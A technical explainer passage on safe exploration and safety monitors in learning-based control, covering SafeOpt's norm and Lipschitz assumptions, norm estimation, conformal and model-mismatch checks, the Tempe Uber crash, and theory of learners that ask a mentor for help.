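A guarantee that holds "with probability 1 − δ" allows for unrepresentative data, but it depends on constants that engineers put into the calculation, such as how fast danger can increase or how large a measurement error can be. If one of these constants is wrong, the true probability of failure can be far above δ.

In the drone-tuning example, a lower bound of 0.6 and an assumed Lipschitz constant of 2 let SafeOpt certify every setting within 0.3 of setting 1.0. If the score can change by 4 per unit, the score at a distance of 0.3 may be 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, below the limit of zero. Only settings within 0.15 are sure to be safe. More flights at 1.0 can make this worse, because a higher lower bound there lets SafeOpt certify settings further away.

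### The norm behind SafeOpt's margins

The lower bound of 0.6 depends on a second assumption, which determines β, the number of standard deviations that SafeOpt subtracts from its mean prediction. If the score function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, then with β = 2 the interval contains the true score at a given setting about 95 percent of the time. But the drone has one fixed score function, which may be unusual. A guarantee that covers every smooth enough function requires an upper limit on the function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm.

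The norm measures how large and abrupt a function's changes are, relative to a *kernel*. A kernel is a formula for how closely the scores at two settings should agree. The usual ones equal 1 for identical settings and fall towards 0 as the settings move apart. If the score changes by *D* between two settings with kernel value *k*, the norm is at least

*D* / √(2(1 − *k*))

A function that changes by 1 between two fairly different settings (*k* = 0.5) must have a norm of at least 1. If the two settings are very similar (*k* = 0.98), the norm must be at least 5.

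*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, gives a multiple that engineers can compute:

β = *B* + (*R*/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(*I* + *K*/λ)/δ))

*B* is the assumed limit on the norm, and *R* describes the size of the measurement noise. *K* is a table of kernel values for the settings tried so far, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process. The second term is never negative, so if *B* is 10, the margin is at least 10 standard deviations.

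Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of replaced the proven multiple of the posterior standard deviation with a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4, so the safety theorem no longer applies.

### How often the wrong margin causes failures

They first tested whether a margin of 2 standard deviations contains the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each one, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, the function left the interval for at least one input in 27 percent of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. This was a demanding test, because the measurements came from only a quarter of the range over which the interval had to hold.

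An error in the interval doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran the algorithms. They did 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10, and set the permitted failure probability to 1 percent for the versions with a proven formula. Their own alternative, LoSBO, doesn't use the norm for safety.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
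|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With a norm limit of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, the average failure rate was still below 1 percent. But the theorem's 1 percent limit applies to every function, and the worst one failed at 13 times that limit. The worst case matters because an engineer is tuning one particular machine and can't rely on an average over many.

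The kernel can also be wrong. Its *length scale* determines how far apart two settings can be before their scores stop being closely related. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, SafeOpt with the proven formula was unsafe in 12.6 percent of all runs. They also report a rate of 9.4 percent for the worst function. At least one of these figures is wrong, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1 percent.

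Newer methods for reinforcement learning make similar assumptions. Vignola and colleagues, for example, require a known bound on the norm of the error in their initial model. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that if the kernel can't represent the true system, the guarantee applies only to the best approximation the kernel allows.

### When the margin is too wide to explore

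Choosing a very high norm limit avoids these failures but can prevent exploration. SafeOpt never started exploring in 30 percent of runs with the correct limit and in 68 percent of runs with twice that limit.

In the drone example, the mean score at setting 1.0 is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.15. To certify the next setting, 0.1 away, the lower bound has to be at least 0.2. If the bound subtracts 2 standard deviations from the mean, it is 0.6. If it subtracts 10, the standard deviation has to fall to 0.07, which takes roughly five times as many flights at the same setting. If it subtracts 20, certification takes about 18 times as many.

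It is also unclear what counts as a high limit. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that they know of no way to derive a norm limit from what engineers usually know, such as how strongly a motor responds to a change of setting.

### Relying on the slope alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the norm from the safety test. It certifies a setting *x*′ if some measurement *y* at a setting *x* satisfies

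*y* − *E* − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

*E* is the largest possible measurement error. As in SafeOpt's rule, *L* is the Lipschitz constant, *d* the distance and *h* the safety limit. If the drone measures a score of 0.9, the error is at most 0.3 and *L* = 2, every setting within a distance of 0.3 is safe. The proof is that the true score at *x* is at least *y* − *E* and can fall by at most *L* × *d* between *x* and *x*′.

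The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to try next, so a poor model can waste flights but can't make them unsafe. Engineers can therefore adjust β freely to explore faster. If both constants are correct, safety is certain, not just probable. However, there is no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some unusual cases.

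LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the table, but these tests did not cover a wrong Lipschitz constant. The team set the constant by measuring the slope of each test function on a fine grid and adding 10 percent, which is impossible when the function is unknown. If the true constant is 4 instead of 2, LoSBO certifies the setting that scores −0.6, just as SafeOpt does.

A maximum slope is easier to interpret than a norm, and engineers can sometimes get one from physics or a detailed simulator. But the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding an upper limit on the slope is not trivial. Estimating it from safe trials is risky because functions are often steepest near the point of failure. Suppose a controller multiplies the system's error by *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, an initial error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if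 *a* = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001. Trials at slightly lower values of *a* would give little warning of this growth.

The proof also assumes that measurement errors never exceed a limit, *E*, but normally distributed errors have no maximum. If engineers set *E* at four standard deviations, about one measurement in 30,000 will overstate a setting's safety by more than the proof allows.

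### Estimating the norm from data

Measurements give a lower limit on the norm but not an upper one. The function must change abruptly enough to pass through the measurements, but it could also have a narrow dip between two measured settings, which would raise the norm without changing any measurement.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) uses random functions to set a limit on the true function's norm. It generates many functions that fit the measurements, calculates their norms, and sets the limit at or above the average norm plus a margin. This works if the average norm of such functions is at least as high as the true norm.

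*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces that assumption with the assumption that the true norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of randomly generated functions. With 1,000 random functions, the paper's settings let the algorithm discard nearly 80 of the highest norms and use the highest remaining one as an upper limit on the true norm. This limit holds with 90 percent probability, at a 99 percent confidence level.

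In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for only two. The test favoured the method, because the test functions came from much the same kind of random generator as the comparison functions, and the measurements came from the whole range of settings, including ones that a safe learner might have to avoid. The method also tuned a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that the real score function is fixed and nobody has access to the distribution that produced it.

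Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm without using random functions. They measure a function on finer and finer grids, record how the lower limit on its norm rises, and use a theorem about the rate of this rise to estimate where it will end. The paper describes one version of the algorithm as always giving an upper limit, but in tests with 16 known norms it fell short of the true value once, by 0.00007. The method is very accurate, but it needs exact measurements on a dense grid covering the whole range, which a learner that needs SafeOpt cannot safely take.

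### Sampling the noise

*Scenario* methods replace a formula for the noise with samples of it. The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) draws simulated measurement errors and uses the largest as a limit. With the paper's configuration and a single function to measure, it draws 71 errors for the first measurement and more for later ones. The approach also works for noise that varies between settings or occasionally produces very large errors. It still needs a known norm and a way to sample realistic noise. The paper notes that most algorithms in the field still use a fixed β.

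In one example with such noise, the standard formula led to an unsafe trial and the new method didn't. But the standard formula used a noise level of 0.00001, while the true standard deviation at a setting of 0.5 would be about 0.11. The failure may therefore come from a noise estimate roughly 11,000 times too low rather than the shape of the distribution.

The proof also doesn't establish the safety theorem's 90 percent figure for the whole run, because it limits the chance of an excessive error to 10 percent only for each measurement separately. Over 20 independent measurements, the chance of at least one excessive error could be as high as 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The real risk is probably much lower, because slack in the other limits would often compensate for such an error.

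### Adjusting the margin after failures

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the function's smoothness. Its algorithm raises β after an unsafe trial and lowers it a little after a safe one. If failures become too frequent, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm uses only settings known to be safe at the start until the failure rate is low enough.

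This method keeps the share of unsafe trials below a chosen limit, for example 2 out of 20, even if the kernel is wrong. Engineers still need a safe starting setting and a signal that shows whether each trial was safe. If that signal is noisy, they also need a bound on how often large errors occur. The proof requires the permitted number of unsafe trials (the permitted share times the number of trials) to exceed 1, so the method can't promise a run without failures.

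Zhang and colleagues tested the conformal method on film recommendations, counting a rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, was set to allow no unsafe recommendations but made some. The conformal method kept unsafe recommendations within its set limits. A user can ignore a bad film, but the method's adjustment would come too late for a drone that crashes on its first unsafe trial.

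### Uncertainty estimates from neural networks

SOOPER, Dyna-SAuR and many other methods for larger systems measure uncertainty by the disagreement between neural networks. For a monitor, this disagreement must be higher where the predictions are worse, and it must also be large enough.

*UNIQ* (2026), a paper on learning from a fixed dataset, describes favourable evidence that the networks agree near their training data and disagree further away. But the size of the disagreement varies from task to task, so *UNIQ* rescales it. The title of *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests uncertainty estimates in a learned model for robots, describes the same problem.

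A monitor can fail simply because its uncertainty estimate has the wrong scale. In the example of the drone flying into a gap between buildings, the monitor eventually allowed the flight at a total estimated cost of 9.2, including a penalty of 1.2 for uncertainty. If the disagreement should have been three times as large, the penalty would be 3.6 and the total 11.6, above the budget of 10. Engineers could correct this by raising the penalty weight, but they would need to know how much too small the disagreement was.

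Eisele and colleagues set the thresholds for their reliable region using rules of thumb based on the model's training data. Their accuracy check of the cart-pole models is direct evidence that such thresholds can work, but only for parts of one small system.

Longer predictions can be less trustworthy. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studies models that predict a compressed internal description of the system instead of its positions and speeds, as many camera-based methods do. Over long simulations, the disagreement stopped reflecting the model's accumulated error, and the model overestimated the reward. The study concerns reward, but a monitor that uses such a model to simulate a fallback for many steps could similarly underestimate safety costs.

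Rescaling on held-out data corrects the estimates for situations like those in the data. But a monitor has to evaluate actions that lead to new situations, where the correct scaling factor may be different. Measuring the factor there requires data from a simulator, which has its own errors, or from the real system in states that the monitor has not yet certified.

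## When the physical system departs from the fallback's model

Even when its statistics are sound, a certificate applies only to the machine the engineers modelled. In the example of the car heading for a wall at 10 m/s, the monitor assumes that the fallback can brake at 5 m/s². It switches control about 11 m from the wall, which leaves 10 m for stopping after one more control step. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 10), or about 4.5 m/s.

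The monitor did its arithmetic correctly and the fallback braked as hard as it could, so the software did not malfunction. With this error, a car that starts braking at its calculated stopping distance always hits the wall at about 45 percent of its original speed. A car traveling at 20 m/s would hit it at about 9 m/s.

### Why the monitor and the fallback fail together

Adding a second safety component helps most when the two are unlikely to fail at the same time. Here, the monitor's decision to intervene and the proof that the fallback is safe both assume a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². If the brakes are worn, the monitor intervenes too late and the fallback also brakes too weakly. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A second monitor that used the same figure would also intervene too late.

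The learner makes this error more likely to cause a crash. At 10 m/s, the monitor treats a car 10 to 12.5 m from the wall as recoverable, but a car with worn brakes can't stop in that distance. A driver who always brakes 30 m away never enters this band, but a learner rewarded for shorter journeys gains by braking as late as the monitor allows, so it may enter the band on every trip. So a long record of safe driving before the learner took over is weak evidence that the model is accurate at the distances where the learner will brake.

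In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues point out that a learner with no information about the unsafe region may keep trying to enter it. They add a penalty that is small well inside the safe region and grows without limit toward its edge. In their cart-pole simulation, the learner with this penalty learned the task sooner and triggered fewer overrides. The penalty also keeps the learner away from the states where a modelling error does the most harm.

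### Kinds of mismatch

Worn brakes are one of several errors that can defeat the fallback. Suppose again that it takes over 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Any one of these changes leads to an impact at about 4.5 m/s:

| What the model gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Weaker actuation | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 |
| Delayed actuation | The brakes respond 0.2 s late |
| A disturbance beyond the assumed bound | A downhill slope pushes the car forward at 1 m/s² |
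| A wrong state estimate | The car is 2 m closer to the wall than its sensors indicate |
| An omitted mode of behaviour | The tyres have no grip on a 2 m patch of ice |
| A missing failure state | A person is standing 2 m in front of the wall |

The errors are equally severe here, but engineers would have to find them in different ways. A brake test would reveal weak or slow brakes, but no test of the car's dynamics would reveal the last error, because the model of the dynamics is correct.

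*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) tested weak actuation and unexpected wind together. A simulated quadrotor had to descend through five narrow gates while carrying a payload that raised its mass by 30 percent, so the same thrust accelerated it less. The wind reversed three times without warning. A barrier filter whose fixed model left out both changes avoided collisions in 46 percent of 26 runs and never reached the goal. Three filters that continually estimated an unknown outside force, but not the payload's effect on thrust, were safe in 62 to 88 percent of runs.

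A design choice contributed to those three filters' collisions. When a filter found no command that met all its conditions, the software used the unfiltered controller's command, and this happened before every collision. Following an earlier safe plan instead, as Black-Box Simplex does, might have prevented some of the collisions.

Another filter in the same study assumed the worst case within fixed bounds on wind and drag. It scored 100 percent for safety, but only by climbing out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never returning. The safety test covered the ten obstacles but did not count leaving the arena as a failure.

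Akametalu and colleagues tested disturbances beyond the filter's bound by flying a real quadrotor indoors. They set the bound to a tenth of one that had matched the measurements in an earlier flight. The quadrotor left its computed safe region several times and hit the ground twice.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes software that did not account for a hazard and then delayed its own emergency response.

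The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. With 3.9 seconds left, the car was about 74 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within the software's braking limits.

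The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false detections would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the human operator was to take over, but no alarm sounded. After the pause, the design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision entirely. Braking could no longer do that, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

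Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. The impact speed would still have been roughly 30 to 35 mph. The wrong predictions in the preceding four seconds mattered more, and the emergency logic depended on them.

Uber's real fallback was the operator, who looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

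The car also had Volvo's emergency-braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, but they support keeping a monitor that does not depend on the main system's predictions. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

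### Filters that rely on a learned world model

Camera-based robots often use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts a compressed description of the system. Engineers can train a monitor and a fallback entirely on these predictions. Any error in the world model can then affect both.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and two forbidden regions. The training data had no examples of the car entering one of these regions, and the model predicted that a car there would jump to a safe place. A monitor trained on such predictions learns to treat the region as harmless.

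The UNISafe filter, like Dyna-SAuR, treats strong disagreement between several networks' predictions as a failure. The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Contact between the blocks makes the outcome hard to predict. Each row in the table covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did neither | Filtered |
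|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model alone | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter based on the world model alone prevented only about a quarter of the failures, although its training data included unsafe runs. UNISafe prevented about half, but it intervened far more often.

Disagreement can also miss an error completely. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks in UNISafe had learned from the same normal driving and made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car crashed.

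Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes one step later. Their filter assumes the next prediction could be wrong by up to a distance *q* and uses the lowest safety value within that distance. It sets *q* to a percentile of the recent errors. With their settings, the percentile rises by 4 points when an error exceeds *q* and falls by 1 point otherwise, so the changes balance when a fifth of the errors exceed *q*. In the slippery zone, the errors grew immediately and the filter steered the car away in time.

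Another test of wrong state estimates used a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The filters received images that were about two-thirds of a second old. The new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier one. Each run replayed recorded commands, so the test shows how well the filters intervene, but not how well a controller recovers and finishes the task afterwards.

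The theorem behind this filter guarantees much less than these results show. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the distance the filter allows for, but it does not directly limit crashes. In another of Cao and Bansal's simulations, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With that test's settings and a run of 100 steps, the theorem limits such errors to 47 percent of the steps (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17), with 95 percent probability. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and an override can make that assumption false. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

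### Random noise and constant errors

Tests with random noise can make a filter look more robust than it is. Tayal and colleagues added noise to the steering of a simulated vehicle that used their learned barrier function. Noise of up to 20 percent of the steering range lowered the share of safe runs only from 98.3 to 97.9 percent.

This noise had a mean of zero, so much of it cancelled out. If the car's braking varied randomly by about 1 m/s² around 5 m/s² at each step, its stopping distance would typically change by about half a metre, whereas a constant loss of 1 m/s² would add 2.5 m.

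Errors in the model had a larger effect. With the true dynamics, 0.5 percent of runs were unsafe, compared with 1.7 percent with the usual learned model and 3.7 percent with a model that had only a quarter of the training. When Tayal and colleagues used the learned model to train the barrier function as well as to apply it, 5.4 percent of runs were unsafe. That fits the common-cause explanation, although training this way also exposes the barrier function to predictions about actions missing from the recorded data.

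### Allowing for larger errors

The simplest remedy is to assume a wider range of errors. If the monitor assumes braking of only 4 m/s², it takes over about 13.5 m from the wall, and the worn brakes can stop the car in time. If it assumes 3 m/s², it takes over at about 17.7 m. A car that can see 40 m of clear road could then drive at only 15.5 m/s, even with brakes in perfect condition, compared with 20 m/s under the original assumption.

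If the bound on the disturbance is too wide, no state can be certified as safe. A drone that can accelerate upwards at no more than 3 m/s² has no safe height above the ground if the model allows a permanent downward push of 4 m/s². Akametalu and colleagues therefore start with a cautious bound and replace it with one learned from flight data. In their first experiment, the learned bound was too optimistic in places, so they needed a way to detect this during flight.

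### Checking the model during operation

Their monitor measures the current disturbance and compares it with the range the model allows. For a single disturbance, the reliability margin is

1 − |measured value − centre of the range| / half the width of the range

The margin is 1 at the centre, 0 at the edge and negative outside. When it falls to a chosen threshold (0.1 in the flights), the monitor shrinks the safe region to the states with a higher safety value than the current state, and the fallback takes over.

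Suppose a car's brakes deliver 5.5 m/s² and, in the model, slopes change its acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s² either way, so the worst-case braking is 5 m/s². The car is 16 m from the wall at 10 m/s when it reaches a slope that pushes it forward at 1.5 m/s². The margin is 1 − 1.5/0.5 = −2, so the fallback takes over at once. The car brakes at 4 m/s² and stops 3.5 m from the wall. Without the check, the fallback would not have taken over until the car was about 11 m from the wall.

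In the flight with the bound that was ten times too small, this check detected the error immediately. The quadrotor retreated towards the height with the highest computed safety value and stayed off the ground until the software had calculated a new region. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes a similar test with a fan. Correcting for the sideways airflow used some of the quadrotor's control authority and disturbed its height, an effect the model did not include. The quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground without the check but avoided the area when the check was on. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the check can work but not how often it would.

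This kind of check can find only errors that affect the car's current behaviour. The slope affects the car while it is still cruising, but worn brakes have no effect until the car brakes. If the fallback is the first to brake hard, the check can detect the wear only once the car is already braking as hard as it can. The car would need to test its brakes earlier, while it still has plenty of room.

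A higher threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, and Uber's pause shows how fear of false alarms can weaken a protective system.

### Keeping several candidate models

AL-Sunni and colleagues' own filter keeps a large collection of models (11,341 in the gate simulation) with different winds, drags and payloads. It scores each model by how well that model predicted the last 0.1 seconds, then allows only commands that meet the barrier condition under every model whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of zero, the filter normally uses only the best-fitting model. If the tolerance is very large, commands must meet the condition under every model in the collection.

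This filter was safe and reached the goal in all 26 runs. In another test, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. On a real drone flying past an obstacle beside a fan, the filter had no violations in eight runs, while a filter with a fixed model had violations in six.

The simulation favoured the new method, because its models included the payload and covered winds almost five times as strong as the real wind. Even 26 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11 percent. A test with a small race car is harder to interpret, because the controller with a fixed model crashed both on slippery plastic tyres and on rubber tyres, the kind engineers had used to fit the model.

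The safety theorem requires that the filter always keep at least one model no more optimistic than reality, and that some command satisfy every model it keeps. Recent data may not ensure the first condition. Suppose the car has four models, with braking of 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s². While it cruises, all four predict its motion equally well. With a filter that keeps every model that fits well, the car would plan for 3 m/s², but a filter that keeps only a single best fit could choose the 6 m/s² model. Braking gently would provide the data needed to distinguish the models.

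### Stopping when the model is in doubt

A robot can also stop or retreat whenever its model seems unreliable. In Cao and Bansal's vase simulation, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the timing was altered or the images were delayed, but the arm often stalled and never finished the task. Stalling does little harm if the arm can wait and someone can restart it.

Stopping is less safe in other places. The retreating quadrotor still needed working rotors to stay in the air, and a car that stops on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that drives on. Stopping is also risky on ordinary roads. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unexpected braking, but a car that stops in traffic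 whenever its model is in doubt would increase the risk of rear-end collisions.

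## When no certified fallback exists

Stopping is also a fallback, and somebody has to know that it is safe where the system is. In an unfamiliar environment, there may be no fallback that anyone knows is safe. The learner can then explore anyway, give up exploring, or ask a supervisor.

### What thorough exploration leads to

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that exploring anyway ends badly. They study a single run without resets and a learner that is *asymptotically optimal*. This means that in every environment a computer could simulate, with probability 1,

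best achievable value from now on − learner's value from now on → 0

This is a modest standard because it doesn't count past mistakes. A drone that has crashed and broken still meets it, since no policy could do better from that state.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem assumes that nothing the learner can do in the true environment lets it earn close to the maximum reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the drone's destruction, the drone eventually either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, for instance because someone has locked it in a hangar. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

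An asymptotically optimal learner must repeat every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the drone flies between two towers 20 times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the 21st flight and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The drone never makes that flight, so it observes and does the same things in both environments. In the second one, it is always one flight away from the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. If each flight has a 1 percent chance of destroying the drone, its chance of surviving 500 of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

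Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for learners that approach the optimum only on average over time. Both proofs assume that the learner performs well in every computable environment. The conclusion doesn't apply when there is a certified fallback, because the fallback comes with knowledge that rules out some environments.

A learner can also avoid it by giving up the guarantee. In one of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 at first but may give 1 from some unknown step onwards. A learner that maximises its expected reward, with a discount factor of 0.9, should try the second action at the start, because a single try raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and gets no reward, the expected value of a further try is less than 0.46, so it stops exploring, even though the action might have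 started giving rewards at step 101.

### A pessimist with a mentor

If someone else can demonstrate what is safe, the learner doesn't have to find out by trying. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that plans for the worst case and can let a mentor choose its next action. The learner assigns probabilities to a list of world models, takes the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of the total probability, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

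To decide whether to ask the mentor, the learner draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and computes the reward the mentor would earn. It asks if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero. In the limit, the learner's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero.

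The safety theorem is about events that have never happened. The probability that the learner is ever the first to cause a given event, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the probability the learner initially gives to the true world model. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. *c* is the second model's initial probability divided by *w*. No data can distinguish the two models before the event, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at *c*. If β is high enough, the learner always plans for the second model, under which causing the event has no value.

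Engineers therefore don't have to describe the disaster in advance, as long as the world models are complex enough to detect it. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If *w* is one in a million and *c* is one in a thousand, 1 − β must be 1 in 100 billion to keep the probability below 1 percent. Letting the mentor act for a long initial period would help by raising *w*. The theorem also applies to harmless new events, so a very pessimistic drone might leave its first flight down any new street to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long learning takes, and nobody can compute the learner's policy except for very simple sets of models.

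### Inferring safety from what an adviser might do

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains rates by assuming more. The learner has a finite number *N* of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take a best long-term action with probability above ε.

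The learner follows the best policy for one hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not discarded. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take this action here, the learner delegates the step to the adviser. Otherwise, the action is safe as long as the learner has not discarded the true hypothesis, because the adviser might take the action and the adviser never enters a trap.

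Kosoy proves that the share of the achievable reward lost is at most of the order of

[*N*⁶ ln *N* × (1/ε + *A*) × (*m* + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

where *A* is the number of actions and *m* measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. Falling into a trap early would cost a large share of the reward, so this also limits the chance of that. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the learner delegates only about ten times as often in total, and the bound on the lost share falls to a tenth. The starting point is poor, however. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.05 and *m* = 9, and leaving out the constant, the bound allows the learner to lose everything unless the horizon exceeds about 580 million steps.

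### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A real drone never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that this works nearly as well when the situations are similar. If the drone uses the mentor's action from a situation a distance *d* away, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most *L* × *d* from what it would be with the mentor's action for the present situation. The drone asks for help when the present situation is too far from every one in which the mentor has demonstrated the action it intends to take. It also asks at random times, to keep learning the mentor's policy.

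The aim is for the gap between the learner's total risk of catastrophe and the mentor's to approach zero as the number of steps *T* grows, while the learner asks about a shrinking share of steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose the wind falls into 10,000 equally likely narrow bands. In each band, passing a tower on one side carries no risk, while passing it on the other carries a small risk, which peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the band and averages half that. The safe side varies from band to band without a pattern. If the drone makes a million flights and asks the mentor 1,000 questions, it gets no answer for at least 9,000 bands. If it guesses wrong in half of those, its chance of surviving all the flights is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would never crash.

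The aim is achievable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend this result to earning reward in a single run without resets. The regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions both grow at most like

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

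where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. With four features this is *T*^0.9. Leaving out constants, that allows about 250,000 questions in a million steps, and the share of steps with a question falls to 1 percent only after 10²⁰ steps. The learner needs so many because it starts with no data and must cover the whole range of situations with questions. An initial set of recorded data could reduce the number considerably. The proof also assumes that the learner measures the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

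### When the supervisor is wrong or late

A mentor's mistakes weaken these learners' guarantees in different ways. Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with the mentor, so if the mentor has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe over the run, the guarantee allows the learner about the same risk. Cohen and Hutter's theorem excludes events that the mentor has already caused, so once the mentor crashes the drone in some new way, the bound on that kind of crash no longer applies to the learner.

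If the adviser takes a fatal action by mistake once in a thousand times, Kosoy's learner may infer that the adviser is willing to take it, classify it as safe, and then take it every time.

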